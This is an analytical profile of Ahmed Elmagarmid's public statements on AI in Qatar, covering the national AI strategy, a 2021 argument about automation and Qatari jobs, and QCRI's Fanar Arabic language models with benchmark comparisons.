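# Ahmed Elmagarmid's public statements on AI opportunities and governance for Qatar

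## Who is Ahmed Elmagarmid, and in what capacity does he speak about AI?

Ahmed Khalifa Elmagarmid is a computer scientist who founded the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) in Doha in 2010 and has led it ever since. QCRI is a national research institute within Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU), a member of Qatar Foundation, which is a private non-profit organisation for education and research. QCRI's staff wrote the proposal behind Qatar's 2019 national AI strategy and later built Fanar, an AI system designed mainly for Arabic. When Elmagarmid speaks publicly about AI, he is usually presenting this work as QCRI's head.

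### A database researcher

Elmagarmid trained in the United States, earning a bachelor's degree in computer science from the University of Dayton in 1977 and a doctorate from Ohio State University in 1985. In 1988 he won a Presidential Young Investigator award, a National Science Foundation prize for researchers early in their careers. He then spent most of his academic career at Purdue University in Indiana. He taught and did research there for 22 years and directed both the Indiana Center for Database Systems and Purdue's Cyber Center, according to *Prof. Ahmed Elmagarmid*, a biography on the website of Aristotle University of Thessaloniki in Greece. He also worked as a chief scientist at Hewlett-Packard in Palo Alto.

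He specialises in data integration and data quality. Integration means combining records that different organisations keep in different formats, so that one query can reach all of them. Data quality work involves finding duplicates, gaps and errors in those records, and ways to repair them automatically. His profile on HBKU's research portal, *Dr. Ahmed Khalifa Elmagarmid*, lists six books, more than 180 papers, eight patents, and software that grew into start-up companies. In 2019 he received the Contributions Award from SIGMOD, the Association for Computing Machinery's data management group.

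AI systems learn from data, which is Elmagarmid's research subject, so he speaks within his own field when he discusses the state of a country's data. He has no comparable research record on employment, schooling or regulation. His standing on those topics comes from his office and his long service on Qatari boards and committees.

According to his HBKU staff page, *Dr. Ahmed Elmagarmid*, he served on the committee of expatriate Arab scientists that planned Qatar Foundation's research programmes and started its three national research institutes, including QCRI. He therefore helped plan QCRI before he led it. A Qatar Foundation profile, *Keeping Arabic Alive and Thriving in the Digital Age*, describes QCRI as having "existed only on paper" when he arrived.

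HBKU also lists him on the board of MEEZA, a Qatari information technology company, and on bodies connected with the Sidra hospital and the Qatar Genome Project. This list may be out of date. Nearly the same paragraph, including the board seats, appeared next to his name on a QCRI blog in October 2018, and HBKU has apparently not revised it since.

### His posts in 2026

Published biographies disagree about whether he holds a second post at HBKU. Qatar University's *Ahmed Elmagarmid*, an undated speaker's note, describes him as both head of QCRI and acting vice president for research at HBKU, and his research-portal profile gives the same two titles. An older copy of his staff page, HBKU's *Dr Ahmed K Elmagarmid*, has "Acting Vice President of Research" at the top, but the current version lists only "Executive Director at Qatar Computing Research Institute". According to HBKU's *Dr. Eyad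 Ahmad Masad*, the civil engineer Eyad Masad "currently serves" as the university's vice president for research. Elmagarmid evidently filled the position for a time and no longer does, so the biographies that still give him the title are out of date.

Elmagarmid may not lead QCRI for much longer. In 2026 HBKU advertised his job in a notice titled *Executive Director*, which set a closing date of 22 September and sought someone who could start in March 2027. The notice doesn't mention Elmagarmid or his plans, and HBKU's staff page still lists him in the post.

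In April 2026 Elmagarmid took on a role closer to government when the Amir of Qatar, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, appointed him deputy chairman of the new board of the Qatar Innovation and Scientific Research Foundation, under Hessa bint Sultan Al-Jaber (Qatar News Agency, *HH The Amir Issues Amiri Decision Establishing Board of Directors*, 2026). Board members serve renewable four-year terms, and they include the chairman of the Qatari AI company Qai. MENA Startup Digest's *Qatar's Newly Formed QISR Foundation Appoints Board To Drive National Research Agenda* (2026) describes the foundation as an independent public body supervised by the Council of Ministers. Because the appointment is recent, it has no bearing on how to read his statements from 2018 to 2025, when he directed a research institute and had an interest in its funding and reputation.

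### From an institute's proposal to a national strategy

Elmagarmid's public record on AI starts in 2018, when QCRI founded the Qatar Center for Artificial Intelligence (QCAI). On 1 October of that year, QCRI (2018) published a post under his name on the new centre's blog. QCAI is now one of the institute's four groups, alongside those for Arabic language technology, cybersecurity and research engineering.

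QCAI's first large product was a proposal for a national AI strategy, finished in February 2019. QCRI accurately called it a blueprint, since a research institute cannot make policy. HBKU's *How Qatar Plans to Become a Global Leader in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) states that its purpose was to "inform and advise Qatar's leadership". The government adopted the blueprint as the national strategy on 29 October 2019 at QITCOM, Qatar's information technology conference.

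*Dr. Ahmed K. Elmagarmid*, a WISH biography for a 2020 health conference, describes him as guiding QCRI's development of the strategy and advising the transport and communications ministry on AI. Guiding the work is not the same as writing the document, so the blueprint is good evidence of what his institute recommended and what he was willing to put before the government, but much weaker evidence that he would have chosen any particular sentence in it.

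The strategy has six pillars:

- Education: teach AI skills at every level, and attract specialists from abroad.
- Data access: make data available to the people who build AI systems, under rules on who may use it and how.
- Employment: prepare workers and employers for the jobs that automation will change or remove.
- Business: use AI to start new companies and to make existing ones more productive.
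- Research: concentrate on fields that matter to Qatar in particular, such as the processing of Arabic.
- Ethics: write guidelines for AI that suit Qatari society and are compatible with international ones.

Gulf Times in 2019 and a 2021 article by Elmagarmid and several co-authors used other names for these pillars, but the different names do not mean the policy changed.

All six share the idea that AI will combine with almost every other field of activity. The strategy calls this "AI+X", where X stands for a field such as medicine, transport or energy. The larger aim is a knowledge economy, which earns its income more from skills, research and data than from natural resources, in Qatar's case mostly gas. Elmagarmid's arguments about growth, talent and jobs start from these ideas.

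The dates also matter because in 2019, AI in government and business mostly meant systems that classify or predict, such as those that flag suspicious payments or estimate a city's electricity demand for the next day. Generative AI produces new material, such as text, pictures, speech or computer code. Systems that generate text use a large language model. Engineers build one by having a program repeatedly guess the next word or word fragment in an enormous quantity of text, and slightly adjusting its internal numbers after each wrong guess. The finished model answers a question by making the same kind of guess repeatedly and stringing the results together. Further training on examples and people's ratings makes the answers more useful. What a model does well depends heavily on its training text, and far more text is available in English than in Arabic.

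ChatGPT, which brought large language models to the general public, appeared in November 2022, three years after Qatar adopted its AI strategy. So when Elmagarmid spoke of AI in 2019, he was mostly referring to a different technology from the one behind Fanar, which QCRI launched in December 2024.

### Does he co-chair the government's AI Committee?

Qatar gave an Artificial Intelligence Committee the task of carrying out its AI strategy, and several biographies list Elmagarmid as the committee's co-chair. One accompanied his invited talk, *AI Beyond the Hype* (Elmagarmid, 2024), at a Muslims in ML event of the machine learning conference NeurIPS. It also lists him as a member of a ministerial-level AI committee of the Arab League. *Ahmed Elmagarmid*, an undated biography on the website of WISE, Qatar Foundation's education summit, calls him co-chair of the "National AI Committee". Speakers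 or their offices commonly supply such biographies, so agreement among them is weak evidence that he held the role.

On 3 March 2021 the Cabinet approved a draft decision to create the Artificial Intelligence Committee inside the Ministry of Transport and Communications. Qatar Tribune's *Cabinet okays decision to set up Artificial Intelligence Committee* reported that the draft gave the ministry three seats, including the head's, and the vice-presidency to a representative of QCRI. Verdict, a trade publication, reported the same arrangement and listed HBKU, QCRI's parent university, as an ordinary member in its own right.

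The committee that met had a different makeup. *The Artificial Intelligence Committee*, a page by the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT), gives its legal basis as Cabinet Decision No. 10 of 2021 and states that the minister named the members in 2022, with Hassan Jassim Al Sayed as chairman. Al Sayed, an adviser to the minister on technical affairs, led the first meeting on 20 November 2022. The member bodies listed in MCIT's *The Artificial Intelligence Committee Holds Its First Meeting* (2022) now include Qatar University and still include HBKU, but QCRI no longer has a separate entry.

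The ministry names the bodies on the committee but not their representatives, so Elmagarmid could have sat on it for HBKU, perhaps as Al Sayed's deputy, without being named on the ministry's pages. No government page supports the title "co-chair", which most likely comes from the vice-president's seat in the 2021 draft, a lesser position.

MCIT's current page, *Artificial Intelligence Committee*, still lists Al Sayed as the committee's chairman. The committee's duties listed there include supervising the strategy, coordinating AI projects across ministries and reporting on progress. The Cabinet has also approved a draft resolution for a National Center for Artificial Intelligence within MCIT, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Qatar Cabinet Approves Establishment of National Center for Artificial Intelligence*.

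In January 2023 MCIT published a statement in which the committee's chairman, Al Sayed, called concerns about ChatGPT "overrated". Anyone who took Elmagarmid for a joint head of the committee might wrongly attribute that judgement to him. Elmagarmid's own remarks are not statements of government policy, even where the government had adopted his institute's ideas.

### What counts as his own view

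Elmagarmid's public statements on AI policy appear in short texts from about eight years; he has not written a book or a long solo essay on the subject. The texts vary considerably in how clearly they show that an opinion is his own.

Elmagarmid is most closely tied to the October 2018 blog post because it carries his name alone. Directors often have help writing such pieces, but by signing it he took responsibility for all of it. He signed as executive director, on the blog of a centre his institute had just opened, and people marking an opening usually talk more about promise than doubts.

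The 2021 article is the best source for his reasons because it is longer and gives arguments for its claims. He endorsed the text and shares its claims with his co-authors, but a reader cannot tell which passages he wrote or which he accepted for the sake of agreement.

Newspaper quotations are often not the most direct evidence of Elmagarmid's views. Reporters who interview him pick two or three sentences from a conversation and tend to cut the caveats first. Many quotations in the Qatari press come from announcements by QCRI or a partner. Identical wording in several outlets usually indicates a shared press release, in which case the outlets count as one source. Officials in Qatar speak in Arabic at many events, so an English quotation can be a translation. Qatar News Agency has spelled his surname in English both as Elmagarmid and as Al Magarmid.

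Communications staff usually prepare the quotations in an institution's press releases, and the speaker approves them. It is fair to hold Elmagarmid to these words because he let them be published under his name. But they are weak evidence of which subjects he considers most important, since the occasion determines the subject. A release about a new language model, for example, will quote him praising language models. The same caution applies to the standing quotation about the knowledge-based economy on QCRI's home page, HBKU's *Research at QCRI*, and to the profiles his employers publish. Qatar Foundation's profile opens with a paragraph labelled as an AI summary, so neither he nor, strictly speaking, any other person wrote its praise for his "bold vision".

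Remarks on a panel or a stage are less rehearsed, which makes them valuable when a recording or full quotation survives. More often, only the organiser's report survives. QCRI held a public talk on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks, with Elmagarmid in conversation with the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. The headline of the university's account, HBKU's *University of Oxford's Michael Wooldridge provided insights on AGI research, challenges ahead*, is about the guest's views. Elmagarmid was there as the host, and a host's questions show what interests him but don't commit him to an answer.

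## What economic case did he make for AI in Qatar from 2018 to 2021?

From 2018 to 2021, Elmagarmid argued that Qatar cannot rely on gas forever and that AI could help it build an economy based on skills and research instead. In 2018 and 2019 he mostly stated this briefly, as an ambition. He and four co-authors gave the reasoning in a 2021 article. They made the unusual claim that Qatar has less to fear from automation than other countries because so many of its citizens are overqualified for their jobs.

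Elmagarmid had been working towards a knowledge economy for Qatar for years before his statements on AI. C21U (2012), a centre at Georgia Tech that studies the future of universities, reported a talk in which he described how Qatar had enlisted scholars, including him, to plan one. By 2018 he was presenting AI as a means to that goal.

### Ambitions in 2018 and 2019

When HBKU announced QCAI in 2018, Elmagarmid explained that QCRI's research already relied on machine learning, which made a dedicated centre "a natural progression".

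In his signed blog post *Impetus for QCAI*, Elmagarmid (2018) gave mainly institutional reasons for creating the centre. He wrote that a single name for QCRI's machine-learning projects would make them easier to explain to outsiders and help the institute recruit "much-needed talent". The centre would also connect separate national efforts and develop a national strategy. His economic argument was brief. He said that countries were racing to develop AI and that QCRI's expertise could help Qatar take its place in "the emerging AI economy". He also said AI could raise productivity in areas such as food security, transport, healthcare and cybersecurity, but he didn't explain how or estimate by how much.

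After the government adopted the blueprint in October 2019, Elmagarmid told Gulf Times that QCRI was "honoured". He added that Qatar could "lead by example and show the rest of the world" how to embrace an AI+X future. The same sentence appears in HBKU's *Minister of Transport and Communications Announces Qatar's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, so it probably came from a prepared statement. The sentence also closely follows QCRI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Qatar* (2019), whose vision is for Qatar to become a role model for "seamlessly transitioning into an AI+X future".

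He was probably thinking more of how Qatar would use AI than of what it would invent, since a country can set an example as a consumer without inventing much. According to Gulf Times, the strategy calls for Qatar to produce world-class AI applications in areas of national interest and to be an "efficient consumer" of AI, with educated citizens, sound laws and ethical guidelines.

The Gulf Times report on the adoption also includes a remark by Ashraf Aboulnaga, a research director at QCRI, that AI replaces jobs in some areas and creates them in others. Elmagarmid's quoted remarks did not mention jobs. He also made no economic argument in an HBKU interview the following April, when he talked about the institute's COVID-19 tools.

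### The argument of the 2021 article

*An AI-Enabled Future for Qatar and the Region* (Aboulnaga, Chawla and colleagues, 2021) appeared in April 2021 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Elmagarmid was the third of five authors. His co-authors were Aboulnaga; Sanjay Chawla, QCAI's research director; Mohammed Al-Mannai; and Hassan Al-Sayed, who is very likely the ministry adviser who later chaired the government's AI Committee.

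Their argument about the economy and jobs runs as follows:

1. Liquefied natural gas brings in over 80% of Qatar's export earnings, but this income is finite. Qatar therefore has "no option but to embrace AI" if it wants to become a knowledge economy and protect its standard of living.
2. Most Qataris hold white-collar government jobs, which are the kind that AI is likely to make redundant.
3. AI that is already on sale or patented could augment nearly 45% of the tasks in Qataris' jobs.
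4. Most Qataris are "overeducated and underemployed", meaning that their work doesn't use the education they have. Training them to work alongside AI will therefore be easier than training workers elsewhere.
5. The trade-off between adopting AI and losing jobs will "not be that stark" in Qatar.

Finite gas income is a reason to look for other income, but it doesn't alone justify choosing AI. The case for AI also depends on the blueprint's AI+X idea, which implies that a country that cannot compete in AI will struggle in whatever other industries it tries to build. This is plausible, although it is a stronger argument for using AI well than for developing it.

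Elmagarmid and his co-authors did not estimate when gas income would fall or how much of it AI could replace. In *Artificial Intelligence in Qatar*, Yuan (2025) of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) later modelled the effect of AI on output per worker. In the optimistic scenario, annual growth in output per worker is one percentage point higher than in the IMF's baseline, which already assumes some adoption of AI. The other scenarios range from 0.8 points below the baseline to 1.7 points above it. One extra point a year would be a large gain, but these scenarios don't show that AI could replace gas exports.

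### Where the 45% comes from

Elmagarmid and his co-authors took the figure in their article from a study by his institute, QCRI, published as Qatar Center for Artificial Intelligence's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Qatar's Labor Market* (2020). HBKU's *AI Impact on Qatar's Labor Market* lists the research team as Chawla, Amin Sadeghi and Ji Lucas, and does not include Elmagarmid.

Chawla's team treated a job as a set of tasks and checked how closely each task's description resembled the text of AI patents. They assumed that a closer resemblance meant AI was more likely to be able to do the task.

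The team began with three million US patents, about half of them for AI inventions from the previous 15 years. Software converted each text into 300 numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers. They then trained a program to predict a patent's official technology categories from its embedding. The correct category was among the program's top five predictions in more than 90% of cases.

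Next they gave the program nearly 20,000 task descriptions from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, and had it categorise each one as if it were a patent. A task's score was the total probability that the program assigned to AI categories. If it gave one AI category 0.5 and another 0.2, for example, the task scored 0.7. A job's score was a weighted average of its tasks' scores, and the team mapped the jobs to sectors of Qatar's economy using national labour statistics.

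The team found very high potential for AI in interpreting data on prices and yields, a task of financial analysts, and very low potential in treating acute illnesses, a task of nurse practitioners. Across all jobs in Qatar, they estimated that 46.5% of tasks could be automated. The estimate was 39.4% when they applied the results of an earlier Stanford study to Qatari data, so the choice of method alone changed it by about seven percentage points.

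Both methods rely on patents, which are an indirect guide to what employers will do. A patent shows that someone has described an invention, but not that it works reliably or that a ministry in Doha would buy it. The task descriptions are also American, and a clerk in Qatar may do different work from one in Ohio. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that studies that find AI patents by keyword can miss relevant inventions and include irrelevant ones. Chawla's team reduced this risk by using the patent offices' own categories.

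The study also predates ChatGPT. When The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, asked Chawla about it in 2023, he said it was "early to say which sectors will be impacted", but repeated that white-collar jobs were more exposed than manual ones.

The article's "nearly 45%" refers to Qataris' jobs, whereas the study's 46.5% covers everyone's. Because the Qatari figure is lower, the two numbers don't support the co-authors' statement that AI will affect Qataris disproportionately. The study's estimate of the work AI could save fits that statement better. Converted into full-time jobs, the saved work comes to 670,064 for expatriates and 49,764 for Qataris, so Qataris account for about 7% of it but only about 5% of the workforce.

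None of these figures is a forecast of job losses. Chawla's team warned that the full-time equivalents were not jobs that would disappear, and called full automation "neither likely, nor desirable". The 2021 article is less consistent. Its opening describes Qataris' occupations as likely to become redundant, but the later passage with the 45% figure is about augmentation, in which AI helps a person do the job. If AI takes over 45% of a clerk's tasks, the employer could assign the clerk more useful work or employ about half as many clerks, so the percentage alone doesn't show how many jobs would be lost.

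### Would job losses be milder in Qatar?

Elmagarmid and his co-authors gave no figure for underemployment, although their reassurance depends on it. According to the blueprint, nearly 40% of economically active Qataris had a university education. That share is high by world standards but hard to reconcile with the claim that a majority are overeducated.

The workers most at risk from AI may also be less educated. Yuan separated jobs that AI is likely to assist from those it is more likely to replace. About 93% of Qatari workers have jobs exposed to AI, compared with 33% of non-Qataris. AI should mostly help 65% of the exposed Qataris, but the other 35%, about a third of all Qatari workers, are at risk of replacement. Most of those at risk are clerical workers, and 75% of Qatari clerical workers have only a secondary education. The 2021 argument applies fairly well to graduates in undemanding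 posts but not to these clerks.

Yuan still expected AI to bring Qatar more opportunities than risks, mainly because private companies had created many skilled jobs of the kind that AI tends to support. Expatriates hold most of those jobs, so this is not evidence that Qatari civil servants will adapt easily.

Underemployment also concerns a person's skills rather than their pay. A graduate who loses an undemanding government job may waste less training than someone who loses a harder job, but still loses the salary. Gulf states share their oil and gas wealth with citizens partly through secure public employment. NEPF's *Artificial Labour Markets in the Gulf*, from an Australian policy website, discusses the 46.5% figure in this context and describes the region's demographics as "bound up with the politics of the labour market".

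Over 80% of Qatari clerical workers are in the public sector, according to Yuan, so what happens to them is largely a political decision. A government unwilling to dismiss citizens could keep them all on while software does more of their work. This would prevent unemployment but worsen underemployment, and the co-authors did not discuss the possibility.

Chawla's team expected little social disruption for a different reason. Expatriates make up 95% of the workforce and don't stay long, so the team thought a conflict between growth and equality was "unlikely to hold in Qatar". But most foreign residents are in the country only because they have a job there. If AI removes that job, the worker may have to leave, which makes the trade-off milder for Qatar but shifts the loss to a household in another country.

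The 2021 article mentions only training for Qataris, but the study also described unemployment insurance, counselling and similar support as "vitally important". *Impact of AI on Qatar's Job Market* (Chauhan, 2020) added plans for a website that would score a worker's own job description and recommend courses.

### Talent and the knowledge economy

To address the shortage of AI specialists in the short term, Elmagarmid and his co-authors suggested fast-track visas for AI engineers, who could work in existing industries such as gas, banking and telecommunications. The visas would also begin to change a workforce made up largely of construction and service workers, many of whom Qatar would need less after it finished building for the 2022 World Cup. In the long term, they wanted schools to teach pupils to work with data from an early age. For example, a mathematics class could fit curves to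 COVID-19 figures, and a geography class could compare how the disease spread in different countries.

In *Qatar plots its AI future*, Araz (2020), an analyst writing for the Middle East Institute in Washington, had already questioned the plan to recruit abroad. Araz noted that Qatar spent only about half a percent of its GDP on research and development, according to a 2015 survey, and concluded that attracting the best people away from rich American and European universities was "a dim prospect". This objection is stronger against the blueprint, which called for top international talent, than against the article's proposal for engineers, who may care more about pay and visas than about a university's reputation.

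Progress on the visas was slow. Yuan described a fast-track scheme as still "being introduced" in early 2025, more than five years after the government adopted the strategy. Education has moved further. AIEOU's *Charting Qatar's AI-Enabled Learning Agenda* describes Qatar as embedding AI throughout its schools and universities. But companies are still trying to build local expertise. In November 2026, the Qatari company Qai and the AI platform Hugging Face held a hackathon for this purpose, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, Hugging Face partner to nurture Qatar AI talent via inaugural hackathon* (2026).

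For the knowledge economy as a whole, the co-authors wanted talent, ideas and investment to come together, and they thought research centres "like QCRI" could be the starting point. As evidence, they listed QCRI technologies that had gone into start-ups, including Arabic speech translation and fake news detection. Researchers could take "entrepreneurial leave" to develop these companies. The co-authors saw the next step as updating the law so that investors could enter and exit the market transparently.

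Elmagarmid had an obvious interest in this part of the argument. *Building a preeminent research lab in the Arab region* (2021), a companion article he co-wrote for the same issue, lists making local businesses more competitive as part of QCRI's mission. The list of start-ups shows that the institute's research was commercialized, but it doesn't include the revenue or employment figures needed to show an effect on Qatar's economy.

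### A "net importer" with a few specialities

According to the 2021 article, Qatar "will remain a net importer of AI technology for the foreseeable future" because its technological base and pool of talent are limited. Five months earlier, Chawla's team had been more optimistic, citing World Economic Forum rankings that put Qatar first in the Middle East and North Africa for ease of finding skilled employees.

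The co-authors hoped for exceptions in five fields where Qatar has unusual data or has already spent heavily:

- Genomics: the Qatar Genome Project's data could support tools for detecting and managing diseases linked to marriage between relatives.
- Arabic: news organisations, universities and research institutes in Qatar could develop language technology together.
- Sport: Qatar could build what it has learned from its sports infrastructure into AI tools for export.
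- Gas: data from the gas fields could lead to specialised products for the oil and gas industry.
- Transport: Qatar could combine data, talent and its large investments to develop new technology.

Food security is missing, although Elmagarmid named it in 2018 and the blueprint included it in 2019. Outsiders would probably find the same data hardest to obtain in genomics. Gas is an odd choice for a plan to diversify, since companies that sell AI to gas producers still depend on the gas industry. The co-authors did not estimate the size of these markets or the competition in them.

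The forecast is compatible with Elmagarmid's hope in 2019 that Qatar would "lead by example", if the example is using AI well. Judging by the suppliers in prominent projects, the forecast has also held up so far. Yuan noted that the government's Hukoomi portal had integrated OpenAI's GPT and that the telecoms company Ooredoo was working with Nvidia. In September 2026, Microsoft's president for the Middle East told Al-Sharq (2026), an Arabic-language newspaper in Qatar, about a project with the Ministry of Justice to automate its processes with AI. These individual cases do not measure Qatar's overall trade in AI.

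If Qatar imports most of its AI, the economic benefit will come mainly from employers who use it to get more done. In the blueprint, QCRI had identified low-cost foreign labour as an obstacle to this. Qatar can bring in workers from poorer countries, so labour-intensive methods are often cheaper than an AI system. The institute recommended financial incentives for businesses to choose AI anyway. Elmagarmid and his co-authors did not mention the problem in 2021, although it affects how much Qatar would gain from imported AI.

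## What has he said since Qatar began building its own language model?

Since 2024 Elmagarmid has spoken about AI mostly in connection with Fanar, QCRI's Arabic platform. He mainly argues that AI developers neglect Arabic, so Qatar should fill that gap rather than try to compete with ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. Arabic is scarce online, but in QCRI's own tests some global models now answer Arabic questions about as well as Fanar, and some other Arabic models do better.

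### From the 2024 agreement to the launch

MCIT announced its collaboration with QCRI and HBKU in May 2024. In MCIT's release *HE the Minister* (2024), the minister, Mohammed bin Ali Al Mannai, spoke of a "considerable gap" between what generative AI can do in Arabic and in English. Elmagarmid said in the same release that the partners would collect Arabic data reflecting Qataris' "shared heritage and traditions", and that QCRI wanted to help protect "our mother tongue in the age of AI". He made no economic claim there, although the 2021 article had listed Arabic among the fields where Qatar might sell technology.

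Qatar's prime minister inaugurated Fanar on 10 December 2024 at the World Summit AI in Doha. At the summit, Elmagarmid told The Peninsula that QCRI was "not trying to create a ChatGPT type", as John (2024) reported in *Fanar aims to bolster global prominence of Arabic language in AI technologies*. He described Fanar as a specialised model for Arabic speakers, whom "the internet has left out a little bit". He said its answers would be "sensitive to our culture" because QCRI had trained it on Qatari, Arabic and Islamic content.

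He put the argument more sharply at a conference on AI in the media in January 2025, according to *Qatar's first Arabic-centric LLM AI takes spotlight in 'AI in Media' Conference* (Abbassi, 2025). "We're not competing with large language models like ChatGPT or Gemini," he said. The goal was to fill "a crucial gap", namely "the lack of attention to Arabic language in AI development". The audience was friendly, since Al Jazeera's training institute organised the conference and Al Jazeera supplies data for Fanar.

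Elmagarmid's talk at the 2024 NeurIPS conference was titled "AI Beyond the Hype: Building a Sustainable Tech Future in Qatar". It might have shown how he argues in front of specialists, but the conference's page for the talk has his biography and no abstract or recording, and no recording appears to be available elsewhere. It is unclear from the title which claims about AI he considered hype.

### Where the figures on Arabic come from

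Three figures usually accompany the argument. In the article on the January conference, Abbassi wrote that Arabic speakers make up as many as 6% of internet users, that Arabic accounts for less than 0.5% of online content, and that 40% of Fanar's training data is Arabic. Abbassi neither quotes nor names a speaker for these figures, so they are not quotations from Elmagarmid.

He does share responsibility for two of them as a co-author of QCRI's first technical paper on the platform. *Fanar* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) puts Arabic at around 0.5% of web data and English at 46%. It also gives a figure of 6%, but for the largest share held by any language other than English. The newspaper may have confused that share with Arabic's. The claim about users is still plausible, since the paper counts 400 million Arabic speakers, about 5% of the world's population.

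The 40% figure is correct for the first stage of training, when QCRI used 40% Arabic, 50% English and 10% computer code. It later raised the Arabic share to 50%. Some of this Arabic was machine-translated from English books, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles, so the share written by Arabic speakers was smaller. Translation also brought in foreign settings. The team found that its model tended to use English names and places in Arabic stories, and generated 30,000 replacement examples to correct this.

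Training on more Arabic would not necessarily have made the model better. In trials on smaller models, a mix with 70% Arabic raised the score on an Arabic commonsense test by two points but lowered English performance by six.

### Why QCRI built its own tokenizer

Elmagarmid also told the January conference that QCRI had developed a tokenizer for Arabic "rather than using off-the-shelf technology". A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model works with. Most developers use a method called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters, merges the pair that most often occurs side by side in the training text into a new token, and repeats this until it has as many tokens as the developers want.

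This works better for English, which forms many words by adding endings, than for Arabic, which typically builds words from a root of three consonants. The root k-t-b, for example, gives *kitab* (book), *katib* (writer) and *maktaba* (library).

Abbas and colleagues illustrate the problem with the word *al-Rahman*, "the Merciful". Byte-pair encoding leaves a meaningless fragment, *rah*, and the letters m-n, which also spell a common, unrelated word that the team translates as "whom". The model has to learn to ignore that meaning when the letters appear in *al-Rahman*. QCRI's tokenizer, MorphBPE, first divides words into meaningful parts, such as the article *al-* and the noun that follows it. It then merges characters as byte-pair encoding does, but never across the boundaries between parts.

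A model does a round of computation for each token, so text that takes three tokens per word needs about 50% more rounds than text that takes two. A model can also consider only a limited number of tokens at once. A limit of 4,000 tokens allows 2,000 words at two tokens per word, but only about 1,300 at three.

In QCRI's tests, MorphBPE matched the meaningful parts of Arabic words better than any other tokenizer. The team described its number of tokens per word only as "reasonable", so the evidence that it improves quality is stronger than the evidence that it needs less computation. Models that used MorphBPE also learned faster and made smaller errors when predicting the next token. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because shorter tokens are easier to predict.

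The first Fanar had two language models, and only Fanar Star, which QCRI trained from scratch, used the new tokenizer. QCRI made the other, Fanar Prime, by further training Gemma 2, a Google model that anyone could download, and kept a trimmed version of its vocabulary. Fanar Prime was much stronger. It correctly answered 67.8% of the 14,575 multiple-choice questions in ArabicMMLU, an Arabic test, compared with 64.2% for Gemma 2 and 53.2% for Fanar Star. The tokenizer probably didn't cause Fanar Star's gap, because Gemma 2 had been trained on far more text. Testers disliked about 13% of Fanar Star's answers, mostly because of factual errors, which the team attributed to the small amount of training text.

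These results also qualify Elmagarmid's claim at the launch that most of the technology in Fanar was "technology that we developed ourselves". That is fair for the tokenizer and the speech recognition, but not for Fanar Prime or for the image generator, which QCRI adapted from an existing model called Stable Cascade. Qatar Foundation went further and credited QCRI with "the first fully homegrown Arabic large language model". At most this describes Fanar Star, and even then "first" is doubtful, because QCRI's own comparison includes Jais, an Arabic-English model from Abu Dhabi that had been trained from scratch by 2023.

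### Fanar 2.0: 7 billion or 27 billion parameters?

QCRI launched Fanar 2.0 at the next World Summit AI in Doha, on 9 December 2025. Elmagarmid called it "a qualitative move from Fanar 1.0", as John (2025) reported in *Fanar 2.0 a major leap in Arabic AI technology*. He said it was larger, handled more than text, and was "agentic", meaning it can use other programs to complete a task. In HBKU's *Fanar 2.0 strengthens Arabic-language AI through deeper intelligence and advanced bilingual reasoning*, he said QCRI was "expanding Fanar's impact across the Arab world".

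Press coverage of the launch gave two sizes for the model, measured in parameters, its internal numbers. In John's article, QCRI's principal scientist Mohamed Eltabakh said the model had grown from 9 billion parameters to 27 billion. The same article later gives the size as 7 billion, without attributing the figure to anyone. Qatar News Agency's *QRCI Executive Director to QNA* (2025) also gives 7 billion, in a background paragraph after an interview with Elmagarmid.

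The correct figure is 27 billion. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper that Elmagarmid co-authored, describes a single main model of that size. The seven billion figure comes from HBKU's release for the first version, *Dignitaries at the launch of Fanar*, and refers to Fanar Star. Reporters evidently reused the old description a year later. They also copied its claim that the training data included over a trillion "Arabic phonetic segments", a phrase that is probably a mistranslation of "tokens". The first Fanar's training data came to nearly a trillion tokens, but only about 410 billion were Arabic.

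With Fanar 2.0, QCRI stopped training its main language model from scratch and instead further trained Gemma 3, a newer Google model, on about 120 billion tokens of carefully selected text. A model built this way normally keeps the original model's tokenizer, so Elmagarmid's remark about QCRI's own tokenizer probably doesn't apply to Fanar 2.0.

Abbas and colleagues report that their first round of training raised Gemma 3's average score on a group of Arabic tests from 63.3% to 66.6%, while its English average barely changed. This is a real improvement for a team with 256 processors, but most of the model's ability came from Google's work. They nevertheless describe Fanar as having "no dependency on external AI providers". That is reasonable if it means QCRI can run its copy without Google's permission, but the team depended on Google having released Gemma.

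### Does the gap still exist?

QCRI's tests allow a direct check because they include MMLU, a general-knowledge test, in both English and Arabic. OpenAI had experts translate the questions from English. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on both versions, on ArabicMMLU, and on the culture part of PalmX, a test of knowledge about the Arab world. Parameter counts are in brackets.

| Model | MMLU in Arabic | MMLU in English | ArabicMMLU | PalmX culture |
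|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar 2.0 (27 billion) | 67.4 | 78.9 | 74.7 | 72.7 |
| Gemma 3, Google (27 billion) | 67.7 | 77.4 | 72.2 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3, Alibaba (32 billion) | 69.3 | 82.3 | 73.1 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.3, Meta (70 billion) | 70.0 | 82.4 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
| ALLaM, Humain, Saudi Arabia (7 billion) | 57.2 | 63.8 | 70.0 | 67.5 |
| Jais 2, Inception, Abu Dhabi (70 billion) | 69.0 | 73.9 | 79.0 | 75.7 |
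| Karnak, Applied Innovation Center (40 billion) | 77.8 | 82.4 | 81.2 | 75.1 |

The three global models (Gemma, Qwen and Llama) all scored 10 to 13 points lower in Arabic than in English. Part of the difference comes from the test set-up, which gave the models five worked examples before the English questions and none before the Arabic ones. But a gap of this size supports the view that Arabic speakers get poorer service.

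Fanar still scored over 11 points lower in Arabic than in English, and its Arabic score was slightly below Gemma's. It beat all three global models on ArabicMMLU, but by no more than 2.5 points, and it scored well below Jais 2 and Karnak. Fanar also came first on a reading test that includes several Arabic dialects, though only 0.8 points above Qwen3 and 0.1 above Jais 2.

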